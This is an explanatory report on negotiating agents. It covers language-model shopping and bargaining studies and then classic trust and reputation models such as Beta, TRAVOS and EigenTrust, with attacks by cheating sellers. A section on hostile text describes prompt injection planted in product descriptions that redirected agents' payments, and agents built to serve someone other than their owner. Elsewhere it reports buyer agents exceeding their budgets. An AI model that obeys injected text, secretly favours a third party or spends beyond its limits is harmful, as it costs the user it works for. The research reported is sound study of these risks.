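Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial much like Kasbah's, with real belongings and real money. In December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The interviews took less than ten minutes. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then haggled in a channel on the company's chat platform without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

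Kasbah's first large trial had nine types of goods, whereas these agents could trade anything people could describe. They could also give reasons. When one agent offered a folding bike for $75, another pointed out that the tyres and latch needed work, and they agreed on $65. Two agents arranged for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog for free, so there was no price for a Kasbah curve to adjust.

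Software agents bargained over several issues at once before language models existed. Tête-à-Tête, another Media Lab system from the 1990s, negotiated warranties, delivery times and return policies as well as price, but it needed the shopper's preferences as numerical weights. According to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), earlier negotiating agents worked without language, and the main contest for such agents used predefined utility functions, which are formulas that score every possible deal.

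*From Chats to Markets* (2026) sets up markets in which language-model agents have private preferences on several dimensions and bargain in ordinary messages. Two agents have a deal once they both agree to the same contract. The main advance over Tête-à-Tête is that a shopper can say "I need it by Friday, but I don't care about the warranty" without working out how many dollars each is worth.

The model guesses at whatever a short conversation leaves out. One of the Anthropic employees ended up with the same snowboard he already owned.

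Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied what models choose when the user expresses no preference. They built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows, and asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick one for "a typical person". They generated 500 pages for each of eight product categories, randomly varying position, price, ratings and badges. The table shows the estimated effect of three of these changes on a product that the model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

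| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating goes up by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Shop adds an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Shop adds a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

A product's position on the page also affected the models' choices. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales. Telling the models to ignore position did not help much, and the bias persisted when they read a plain list of products instead of a web page. The models also differed in which products they chose most often. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two chose it about 25% of the time.

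People also favour products at the top of a page, and Allouah and colleagues did not run the same test on people, so it is unclear whether the models chose worse than people would. But some of the models' choices were plainly wrong. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time, a mistake ShopBot would not have made because it sorted offers by price.

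Sellers can exploit a buyer model's biases. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's market share rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the buyer model. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but the most successful one raised market share by almost 24 points. Newer models have since replaced all three buyer models, so the exact biases are probably out of date. Clearer instructions from the user also reduce the influence of these biases. The models became much more sensitive to price when the researchers told them to prioritise it.

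### Strategy, and the model behind it

Kasbah's users could see how their choice of curve affected the price. In the Anthropic trial, some employees asked for tough bargaining and others wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues, but these instructions had no clear effect on the price. Tough sellers got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because their asking prices were higher, and tough buyers did not pay less.

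The choice of model did matter. Anthropic ran four copies of the market, and in two of them each person had a 50% chance of getting the small Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12.

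People did not seem to notice the difference, giving Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. The trial was small, and Anthropic was testing its own models on its own staff. The Haiku deals were also hypothetical, because employees carried out only the deals from a market where everyone had Opus. Still, a Kasbah user who wanted to pay less could choose the frugal curve, whereas someone with a weak language model may not realise that a stronger one might get them a better deal.

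In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of models on price negotiation. Their nine models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, all now superseded. Both agents knew the retail price of the phone, car or house being sold. The buyer's agent also knew its own budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers had estimated with GPT-4o. They could exchange messages for up to 30 rounds. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model, on 50 products with five budgets per product.

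Stronger models generally got better prices, but the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer's model changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while with GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points. If this still holds, paying for a better agent may help a shopper less than it helps a shop. GPT-4o-mini bargained hard enough to make the highest profit per sale, but it lost so many sales that it earned less overall than GPT-4.1.

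Zhu and colleagues also found that some buyers' agents exceeded their budgets or paid more than the retail price. Agents with larger budgets gave in more easily, even though their instructions were to get the lowest possible price. A Kasbah agent couldn't exceed its limit, because ordinary code calculated every offer. Developers can give a language-model agent the same protection by checking each payment in code, but this won't stop the agent from settling too early at a price within the budget.

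Language-model agents also react to how the other side behaves. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), researchers told buyer's agents to act angry, happy or fearful. Sellers conceded almost three times as steeply to angry buyers as to happy ones, but angry buyers almost never closed a deal. A Kasbah seller's agent would have lowered its price at the same rate for every buyer.

### Taking the first acceptable offer

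Kasbah's users complained when an agent took the first acceptable offer, and language-model agents tend to do the same. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, talk to the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. The team, mostly from Microsoft, ran it with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and some small open models.

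A customer might want empanadas and free parking. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the food to the customer, and any other order was worth nothing. If the food cost $15 on average, a $13 meal left the customer $17 better off if it was suitable and $13 worse off if it wasn't.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse with an ordinary search, and worse still when it returned more results. Going from 3 results to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could choose from.

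Every model favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, although by their figures it was only 4.5 times for GPT-4.1 with contractors. Restaurants in such a market would gain more by replying faster than by improving their food. The researchers think the preference contributed to the losses with longer lists, because the first proposals were then more likely to come from unsuitable businesses. The preference alone doesn't prove that customers lost money, since taking the first of several equally good offers does no harm.

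Smith defended the habit in Kasbah's agents by comparing them to someone who advertises a car at a fixed price and sells it to the first person who pays. That makes sense for a seller who has named a price, but not for an agent whose job is to find the cheapest suitable meal. A developer could make the agent wait for several proposals and compare them. Newer models have replaced all of Bansal and colleagues' models, and they might wait and compare without help. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 negotiations with later models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and these were also short, averaging about three rounds.

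### Hostile text and divided loyalty

In the 1996 trial, a Kasbah agent could only ask another agent for its current price, or make an offer and ask for a yes or no. A seller's agent could ask too high a price, but nothing it sent could change the goal of the buyer's agent.

A language-model agent reads its owner's instructions and the seller's messages as text in the same prompt. A dishonest seller can include text that looks like an instruction from the agent's operator, such as to choose this shop whatever the price, and the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection. The text can also be hidden in a product description or a web page.

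Bansal and colleagues put such text in some businesses' descriptions. They also tried ordinary dishonest marketing, such as fake awards, invented reviews and scare stories about rivals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, but in the restaurant market the strongest injection drew an average of 1.6 out of 3 payments to the dishonest business. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injections often redirected every payment. The researchers wrote these attacks in advance, but a real seller could keep trying new wording until something worked.

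One partial defence is to have agents make offers in a fixed format and use ordinary messages only to accompany them, as in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. But hostile text in those messages could still influence which offer the agent makes.

An agent's maker can also design it to serve someone other than its owner. In an example from LaMontagne, a customer is happy with the insurance an agent bought but cannot tell whether the agent favoured "sponsored" policies. Kasbah's users also depended on someone else's software, but they could check its prices against a formula. Smith left out more complex strategies so that users could fully predict what their agents would do.

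### Do agents make their mistakes separately?

If a Kasbah user set a foolish limit, only that user's agent made a bad deal. But prices could still move sharply when many users reacted in the same way. During the 1996 trial, somebody spread a rumour that everyone would get a free watch, and the price of watches fell sharply as people rushed to change their agents' settings.

Agents built on language models can move together without any rumour, because many of them run on the same model. In one experiment from *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), four copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, set prices in two simulated markets. At first all four played identically, so the researchers had to add randomness to the models' choices. The randomness makes individual choices differ, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the copies share.

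A shared model can also change for everyone at once. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model switched from favoring the bottom row of products to favoring the top row, and market shares shifted substantially. A seller could suddenly lose customers without changing its product or price. A hostile message that works on one shopper's agent will also probably work on many others that use the same model.

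## How did the formal models of trust and reputation work?

An agent that bargains well still loses its owner's money if the seller takes payment and ships nothing. In an open market, a buyer's agent may have to choose among a dozen strangers offering the same plums at similar prices. Other buyers' agents could warn it about bad sellers, but some of those agents may be a seller's friends or rivals. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) also describes an agent that sells poor goods, leaves the market as soon as it gets paid, and rejoins later under a new identity.

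Digital signatures can prove which agent sent a message, but Yu and Singh (2002) pointed out in *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management* that knowing who someone is gives you no reason to think they will act in your interest. Researchers therefore built trust models, which let an agent judge strangers by their records and gave it a method that FIPA lacked for deciding how far to believe a message.

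### A number or a set of beliefs?

*A Computational Model of Trust and Reputation* (Mui, Mohtashemi and Halberstadt, 2002) describes Stephen Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis as among the first formal treatments of trust between programs. Marsh represented trust as a number between −1 and +1, which caused problems at 0 and at the extremes. The model also left out reputation, so an agent could learn only from its own dealings. Yu and Singh, in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, wrote that the model was also too complex for online communities.

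Most later models kept the single number but defined it more clearly, as one party's estimate of the probability that another will do something the first party's welfare depends on. This definition comes from the sociologist Diego Gambetta, and Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, calls it reliability trust.

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone thought that a single number left out too much. In their socio-cognitive account, a buyer's trust in a seller consists of beliefs, above all that the seller is able to deliver (competence) and intends to (willingness). Suppose a grower fails to deliver plums for lack of a lorry, and a dealer fails because he sold them to someone else. A numerical model records one failure for each, although the buyer should respond differently. Demanding a deposit might make the dealer more willing to deliver, but it wouldn't solve the grower's transport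 problem.

Castelfranchi and Falcone also argued that a high probability of success is not always enough for trust, because the possible damage may be more than the agent can accept. Even when the possible damage is acceptable, the right decision depends on the stakes. Suppose a buyer must pay $450 in advance for plums worth $500 to it. If the seller has an 83% chance of delivering, the purchase is worth $415 on average, so the buyer should refuse. The chance of delivery would have to be at least 90% to justify paying. Jøsang gives the example of an old rope that someone would refuse to climb down in a fire drill but would use in a real fire, even though the rope is equally reliable in both cases.

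Yu and Singh objected that the socio-cognitive account is hard to put into practice because a program can rarely observe another's intentions. Singh had made much the same complaint about FIPA's message definitions. Numerical models were easier to build, and they dominated. *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems* (Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, 2011) classified 25 models, of which 21 were purely numerical.

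The economist Oliver Williamson objected to the whole project, arguing that if "trust" means a probability of good performance, economists can already describe it in terms of reliability, utility and risk, and the word adds nothing. Jøsang replied that economic models don't explain how to collect ratings from strangers, combine them and deliver the result to whoever needs it. That seems a fair defence of the systems, though he more or less concedes Williamson's point about the word.

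### The Beta Reputation System

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, based their score on standard statistics, where many earlier designers had made up a formula that gave sensible-looking results. Suppose a seller behaves honestly in some fixed but unknown proportion of its deals. Before seeing any evidence, a buyer treats every proportion from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each good outcome makes the high values more likely, and each bad one makes the low values more likely. After *r* good and *s* bad outcomes, the buyer's estimate takes the form of a curve called a beta distribution, whose average is

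(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

This average is the seller's expected honesty:

- A newcomer has no outcomes and gets 1/2, or 0.5.
- A seller with 9 good outcomes and 1 bad one gets 10/12, or 0.83.
- A seller with 1 good outcome and 3 bad ones gets 2/6, or 0.33.

The formula adds one good and one bad outcome to every seller's record. A seller with one good sale therefore scores 0.67, whereas a simple percentage would give 100%. The two added outcomes matter less as the record grows, so a seller with 900 good and 100 bad outcomes scores almost exactly 0.9.

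An outcome can be partly good and partly bad. If the plums arrive a day late, the buyer can report 0.5 good and 0.5 bad. Jøsang and Ismail also suggested giving more weight to expensive transactions, so that a seller can't earn an excellent score from trivial ones.

Combining reports from several buyers only takes addition. If one buyer reports 6 good outcomes and another reports 3 good and 1 bad, the seller's total is 9 good and 1 bad. The order of the reports doesn't matter, but each experience can count only once.

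Simple addition gives a liar's report as much weight as anyone else's, so Jøsang and Ismail added discounting, which shrinks a report according to the witness's own reputation. It works in three steps:

1. Convert each record into three shares that add up to 1: belief, *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2); disbelief, *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2); and uncertainty, 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).
2. Multiply the witness's belief and disbelief about the seller by the belief share in the witness's own record. Whatever is left over becomes uncertainty.
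3. Convert the shares back into good and bad outcomes.

If the witness's own record is *r*ᵥ good and *s*ᵥ bad, a report of *r* good outcomes shrinks to

2*r*ᵥ*r* / ((*s*ᵥ + 2)(*r* + *s* + 2) + 2*r*ᵥ).

The formula for bad outcomes is the same, with *s* in place of *r* at the start. Suppose a witness reports 9 good outcomes and 1 bad one with a seller. If the witness's record is 8 good and 0 bad, the report counts as 3.6 good and 0.4 bad, and the seller's score is 0.77 instead of the 0.83 it would be without discounting. If the witness's record is 8 good and 8 bad, the report counts as about 1.1 good and 0.1 bad, and the score is 0.65. A report from a witness with no record counts as 0 good and 0 bad.

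This approach is weak because a good trader isn't necessarily an honest witness. A grower may deliver excellent plums and still lie about a competitor. Jøsang's 2007 survey separates these two kinds of trust, using the example that trusting Eric to repair a car is different from trusting Bob to recommend a mechanic.

Jøsang and Ismail also gave older evidence less weight. Before adding each new outcome, the system multiplies the existing totals by a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. The table shows a seller who behaves well 25 times and then starts cheating.

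| | After 25 good outcomes | After 5 bad ones | After 25 bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing forgotten (λ = 1) | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Some forgetting (λ = 0.9) | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.14 |

Forgetting makes the score fall much faster once the cheating begins, but it also makes a long record of good service count for less. With λ at 0.9, even a seller with a spotless record cannot score above 0.92.

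Jøsang and Ismail described a version in which a central office collects the ratings and publishes the scores. They assumed that this office can identify every participant and that no agent can change its identity.

By 2007 Jøsang had extended the approach in two useful ways. A newcomer could start at the average for the whole market instead of 0.5, or slightly below that average if the market's operator wanted to make entry harder. The system could also count each level of a five-level rating separately. Ten "average" ratings and an even split between the worst and best ratings both give a score of 0.5, but a buyer would probably want to tell them apart.

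### TRAVOS: when to ask, and whom to believe

A score of 0.5 can mean that a seller is unreliable or that nobody has tried it. TRAVOS, a model from the University of Southampton, makes this difference part of the buyer's decision. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2005), in *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources*, used the same formula as the Beta system for an agent's own experience, but added a measure of confidence. This is the probability that the seller's true reliability lies within a chosen distance of the estimate. With a distance of 0.1, the confidence works out as follows:

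| Own experience | Estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 20% |
| 1 good | 0.67 | 27% |
| 9 good, 1 bad | 0.83 | 67% |
| 90 good, 10 bad | 0.89 | over 99% |

If the agent's confidence is below a set minimum, it asks witnesses. Otherwise it relies on its own observations, so witnesses can't mislead it.

Teacy and colleagues also changed how an agent judges witnesses. A 2004 extension of the Beta system discarded reports that differed too much from the majority. Teacy and colleagues pointed out that this fails when most witnesses are lying, which is quite possible for a new seller. If nobody has really dealt with the seller, the only agents offering an opinion will be those with a reason to lie.

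An agent using TRAVOS instead checks what happened after the witness's earlier reports. Suppose a witness reports 9 good outcomes and 1 bad one, which gives an estimate of 0.83, and the agent sorts estimates into five equal ranges.

1. The agent finds all the earlier occasions on which this witness gave an estimate between 0.8 and 1 and the agent then dealt with the seller in question.
2. It counts how those deals turned out. Say that 9 went well and 1 badly.
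3. It calculates the probability that sellers whom this witness rates so highly really are reliable 80% to 100% of the time. Here that is about 68%.
4. It moves the new report towards complete ignorance by a corresponding amount. The 10 reported outcomes end up counting as about 3.7 good and 0.8 bad.

If only 3 of the 10 earlier deals had gone well, the probability in step 3 would be far below 1%, and the report would have almost no effect.

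The adjustment also limits the damage a witness can do by inventing experience. Teacy and colleagues give the example of a seller with an estimate of 0.66, based on about 800 outcomes. If the agent just added up all the reported outcomes, a witness who claimed some 10,000, half of them bad, would lower the estimate to 0.51. TRAVOS removes most of the weight from such a large claim unless the witness has proved almost perfectly accurate.

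However, the agent needs a history with each witness before it can tell which ones are lying. In a market with millions of buyers, it may never hear from the same witness twice.

### ReGreT and FIRE: more kinds of evidence

Buyers care about different things, and a single score for honesty doesn't capture this. In *REGRET*, Sabater and Sierra had each agent compare what a contract promised with what happened, and rate each aspect from −1 to 1. In their example, goods due on 10 February arrive on the 15th at the agreed price, but with quality C instead of the expected A. Recent ratings count for more than old ones.

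Each buyer then decides what makes a good seller. Sabater and Sierra's example gives quality a weight of 0.6 and gives price and delivery date 0.2 each. Suppose a seller rates 0.5 for quality, 1 for price and −0.5 for delivery. Its overall score is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.4.

A buyer in a hurry might instead give delivery 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. The same seller would then score 0.

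ReGreT also uses the groups that agents belong to. A buyer combines its own and its colleagues' experiences with the seller and with other members of the seller's group. If a new grower joins a well-known cooperative, buyers can initially judge the grower by the cooperative's reputation. Each score has a measure of reliability, which is higher when there are more ratings and they agree.

In a thesis on ReGreT, Sabater conceded that the electronic markets of the time had almost no data on social relations, so a model that used such data was no more useful there than a simpler one. Sabater hoped that online societies would become complex enough to make such models worthwhile.

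FIRE, another Southampton model, combined four sources of information about a seller: the agent's own experience, witness reports, rules about roles (such as expecting good service from a seller owned by the same company), and references that the seller supplied from past customers. With references, a buyer doesn't have to find witnesses, and a seller with only a few customers can still show some evidence. But a seller will naturally choose its most flattering references. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir list FIRE among the models that assumed witnesses do not cheat.

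### Yu and Singh: saying "I don't know"

In the model that Yu and Singh published in 2002, an agent's opinion of a seller has three parts that add up to 1: belief that the seller is trustworthy, belief that it isn't, and ignorance. The agent looks at its latest dealings with the seller, perhaps ten of them. Those above an upper quality threshold count towards trust, those below a lower threshold count towards distrust, and those in between count as ignorance. The Beta system gives 0.5 to both a newcomer and a seller with an evenly mixed record, whereas this model gives the newcomer 0, 0 and 1 and might give the other seller 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

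Yu and Singh combined opinions with Dempster's rule, from a mathematical theory of evidence. One of their examples has two witnesses:

| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Witness 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Combined | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |

The combined value for "don't know" is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, since the buyer remains ignorant only if neither witness knows. When witnesses contradict each other, the rule discards the contradictory part and scales up the rest to total 1. If witness 2 had instead given 0 for trustworthy, 0.6 for untrustworthy and 0.4 for "don't know", the result would be about 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15.

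A buyer deals with a seller if its trust in the seller exceeds its distrust by at least a margin the buyer chooses. Buyers trust and distrust a newcomer equally, so only those who set the margin to zero will deal with it.

Yu and Singh's model has no central office, so a buyer finds witnesses through referrals. It asks its neighbours, the few agents it has chosen to keep in contact with. A neighbour that has dealt with the seller gives its opinion, and one that hasn't suggests another agent to ask. Yu and Singh limited chains of referrals to six steps. They also let agents pass on only first-hand opinions, because otherwise one bad experience could reach the buyer by several routes and look like several experiences.

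The 2002 model treated every witness as honest. In their follow-up, Yu and Singh gave each witness a weight, starting at 1. After the buyer has dealt with the seller itself, it multiplies the witness's weight by

1 − (size of the witness's error) / 2.

If a witness predicts 0.9 and the real experience is rated 0.1, the error is 0.8 and the witness's weight falls to 0.6. After five such reports, the weight is below 0.08. Weights can never rise under this formula, so honest witnesses also lose weight through small errors, but much more slowly.

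### EigenTrust: one score for everybody

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina at Stanford wanted to stop people from spreading fake and infected files on peer-to-peer networks, where users download directly from one another's computers. Their paper, *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, gives each computer, or peer, a single score for the whole network. A peer scores highly if other high-scoring peers were satisfied with its files. Because each score depends on the others, the algorithm computes them by repeated multiplication, the same kind of calculation Google's PageRank uses to rank web pages by the links they receive.

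Each peer first subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones for every other peer, and sets negative results to zero. It then divides by the total, so that the trust it gives out adds up to 1. Take three peers, A, B and C:

- A had 9 good downloads and 1 bad one from B (a net 8), and 3 good and 1 bad from C (a net 2). It gives 0.8 of its trust to B and 0.2 to C.
- B had 5 good downloads from A, and 2 good and 4 bad from C. It gives all its trust to A.
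- C had 5 good downloads from each of the others, and gives each of them 0.5.

All three start with a score of one third. In each round, a peer's new score is the sum of the trust that the others give it, with each contribution multiplied by the giver's current score:

- new A = 1 × B + 0.5 × C
- new B = 0.8 × A + 0.5 × C
- new C = 0.2 × A

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
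| Round 1 | 50.0% | 43.3% | 6.7% |
| Round 2 | 46.7% | 43.3% | 10.0% |
| Final | 47.6% | 42.9% | 9.5% |

Further rounds no longer change the final scores. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

Dividing by the total stops a peer from inflating a friend's score with enormous ratings, since each peer has only one unit of trust to give. But two peers can still give all their trust to each other. If B and C did this, they would keep their two thirds of the score indefinitely, even if A had received only fake files and trusted neither of them.

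Kamvar and colleagues therefore had the network's designers name a few pre-trusted peers, such as its founders. In each round, these peers receive a fixed share of all trust regardless of the ratings. If A is pre-trusted and that share is 20%, B's and C's scores shrink by a fifth every round until almost nothing is left. The method depends on choosing the right peers, and Kamvar and colleagues warn against including anyone who belongs to a dishonest group.

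Several other peers calculate each peer's score, since a peer could lie about its own. They settle disagreements by majority vote.

EigenTrust scores are relative, so a peer that scores 40% in a bad network may be no better than one that scores 10% in a good network. EigenTrust also gives a score of 0 to both newcomers and peers with bad records. To let newcomers prove themselves, Kamvar and colleagues reserved a 10% chance that a download would come from a peer with a score of 0.

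### The models compared

| Model | Evidence used | Where the score is kept | Defence against lying witnesses | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | Ratings from all buyers | Central office | Discounts reports by the witness's own reputation | 0.5, or the market average in the later version |
| TRAVOS | Own experience, then witnesses if needed | With each agent | Discounts reports by the witness's past accuracy | 0.5 with low confidence, so the agent asks others |
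| ReGreT | Own and colleagues' experience of the seller and its group | With each agent | Can give less credible colleagues less weight | Reputation of the newcomer's group |
| FIRE | Own experience, witnesses, roles, the seller's references | With each agent | Assumes honest witnesses | Role rules and any references |
| Yu and Singh | Own experience, or witnesses found by referral | With each agent | None in 2002; then weights that fall with each error | Complete ignorance |
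| EigenTrust | Ratings from all peers | With several other peers | Limits each peer's total trust; relies on pre-trusted peers | 0, with a 10% chance that a download comes from a zero-score peer |

### Assumptions the models share

All these models depend on agents keeping the same identity. In the Beta system, a seller with 1 good and 3 bad outcomes can raise its score from 0.33 to 0.5 by returning under a new name. A starting score of 0 removes this reward, but it makes honest newcomers wait until someone risks dealing with them. Anyone who can create many identities can also use them as false witnesses.

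The models also predict future conduct from past conduct. Teacy and colleagues assumed that a seller's reliability never changes, and admitted that this was often unsafe. They also noted that a seller may treat a valued customer better than a stranger, in which case even an honest witness can mislead. A seller may also behave well to cheat later. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings, partly through honest sales and partly by rating each other. Discounting old evidence lowers a cheat's score sooner, but only after somebody has reported being cheated.

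Somebody must also be able to judge each outcome. TRAVOS records only whether the seller fulfilled its contract. That is easy to judge for 50 boxes of plums due on Friday, but a buyer may not find out for years whether an insurance policy was any good. Even with plums, the buyer may not know whether to blame the seller or a strike at the port.

Finally, a rating has to mean much the same thing whoever gives it. Jøsang contrasts reputation systems with recommender systems such as Firefly, which are designed for people with different tastes. A reputation system treats a difference in taste as a difference in reliability. If one buyer marks down any fruit with a blemish and another cares only about ripeness, adding up their ratings gives a score neither can use. ReGreT lets each buyer choose its own weights for quality, price and delivery, but it still combines colleagues' ratings of quality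 as though they shared the same standards.

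## How did the trust models fare when they were tested?

By the mid-2000s it was hard to tell which trust model worked best, because there were so many and each had its own scale and demonstration. An international group of researchers therefore built the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed, a simulated market where agents from different universities competed using any trust model their designers chose. The competitions ran alongside the AAMAS conference in 2006, 2007 and 2008.

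### A competition in valuing paintings

In ART, each agent ran a business that valued paintings. Teacy, Huynh and colleagues, in *The ART of IAM*, describe the game and the agent, IAM, with which they won it in 2006. Clients paid $100 per painting. The paintings came from ten eras, and each agent knew more about some eras than others. To value a painting, an agent could pay for three things:

- its own appraisal, which became more accurate the more it spent
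- another agent's opinion, for $10, though the other agent might be careless, lie or send nothing
- a reputation value, for $1, which was one agent's rating of another's appraisals on a scale from 0 to 1

The simulator gave the most accurate agents a larger share of the next round's clients, and the agent with the most money at the end won.

The typical error of an agent's own appraisal, as a fraction of the painting's value, was

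*s* + 0.5/*C*

where *C* is the number of dollars spent and *s* is lower for agents that know the era well. With *s* at 0.3, spending $1 gives an error of 80%, $4 gives about 43%, and $10 gives 35%. Spending more than $4 bought little extra accuracy, so IAM always spent $4.

IAM judged the other agents by comparing their opinions with the paintings' true values. It gave more weight to agents whose errors it expected to be small. It also estimated the probability that an agent was lying by checking whether its errors were too large even for an honest agent with the least expertise and the smallest budget. If that probability was above 60%, IAM ignored the agent's opinions but kept buying them to make sure. Above 95%, it stopped buying them and spent one cent on producing any opinion the agent requested.

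Seventeen agents entered the competition, and the best five played ten final games. IAM won, making 28% more profit than the runner-up. Other agents' opinions accounted for 59% of its costs, and nearly all of those opinions came from one accurate rival. However, the finalists sent out more opinions than anyone paid for, possibly because of a bug. Teacy and colleagues calculated that if every buyer had paid, IAM would still have won, but by only about 4%.

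### Why nobody wanted the reputation values

IAM never requested a reputation value, which is surprising because its team included designers of TRAVOS and FIRE, two models that use witness reports. Only one other finalist bought a noticeable number, and they made up about 1% of its costs. In 2007, none of the five finalists exchanged any.

Teacy and colleagues gave two reasons. With only four rivals in a game, IAM could soon learn how each one behaved. The rules also didn't define what a reputation value meant, beyond requiring it to be between 0 and 1, so one agent's 0.7 might mean "better than most" and another's "usually within 30%". The organisers gave a similar explanation and added that direct experience was cheap. An agent could test a rival for $10, a tenth of what it earned from one client.

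Reputation may still be useful in a large market, where a buyer may never meet the same seller twice. But the missing definition would be a problem in a market of any size. FIPA's agents had the same problem with `price`.

The competition also provided little evidence about which trust model was best. Hazard and Singh point out in *Macau* that the results depended on how well each agent understood the game as a whole. IAM's decision to spend $4, for example, had nothing to do with trust.

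### Sellers who set out to cheat

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, asked whether a seller could earn more by cheating than by being honest. They couldn't use ART, partly because it had one fixed price for everything, so they simulated a market of their own:

- There were 100 buyers and three groups of 250 sellers. One group was honest, one cheated at random in half of its sales, and one used a deliberate attack.
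- The market had 1,000 products, most of them cheap. Each seller could supply at most ten, and all sellers charged the same price for the same product.
- An honest seller made a profit of 25% of the price. A cheat shipped nothing and kept all the money.
- Buyers found out whether a seller had cheated them after 14 days. They always reported this honestly, and every other buyer received the report.
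- Each simulation lasted 1,000 days. Kerr and Cohen measured profits over the second half, when buyers had had time to learn.

Kerr and Cohen tested their own system, Basic Trunits, and four others: the Beta system, TRAVOS, Yu and Singh's model, and a model by Tran and Cohen in which buyers learn only from their own purchases. In Basic Trunits, a seller needs a certain number of trust units for each sale, depending on the sale's value, and loses them if it cheats.

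The attacks used only ordinary sales and new accounts:

- **Proliferation:** The seller lists the same goods through many accounts. If a product has one honest seller and the attacker lists it nine times, a buyer who knows none of them will pick the attacker 90% of the time. The attacker does deliver, so this is unfair competition more than fraud.
- **Reputation lag:** The seller is honest for 45 days, cheats for 15 while the complaints are still on their way, then abandons the account and opens another.
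- **Re-entry:** The seller cheats from the first day and keeps replacing its account with a new one.
- **Value imbalance:** The seller is honest about cheap goods and cheats on expensive ones, while keeping enough honest sales to maintain a decent score.
- **Combined:** The seller runs all of these except proliferation at the same time, through separate accounts.

The table shows a cheating seller's average profit as a percentage of an honest seller's. Above 100, cheating pays better.

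| System | Random cheating | Proliferation | Reputation lag | Re-entry | Value imbalance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122 | 332 | 139 | 5,573 | 146 | 6,765 |
| Beta | 63 | 307 | 59 | 229 | 126 | 288 |
| TRAVOS | 58 | 318 | 74 | 310 | 225 | 613 |
| Yu and Singh | 82 | 492 | 270 | 263 | 200 | 723 |
| Basic Trunits | 0 | 521 | 101 | 292 | 35 | 578 |

Designers had typically tested their models against random cheats. Four of the five systems passed that test, but all five failed against the combined attack. The attackers didn't need to know which system the market used, because a failed attack only left them with an idle account.

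### Why re-entry worked so well

Under the Beta system, re-entry attackers sold only 57% as much as honest sellers but made 229% as much profit, because on a $10 item a cheat earned the full $10 and an honest seller earned $2.50. The honest sellers' low margin helped the attackers, but re-entry would have been more profitable than honest selling at any margin below 57%.

Part of the explanation is that a new account resets a bad score to 0.5. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the reputation lag attack also used new accounts and failed against Beta and TRAVOS. In that attack, buyers had already found reliable sellers by the time the cheats came back, and they stayed with those sellers.

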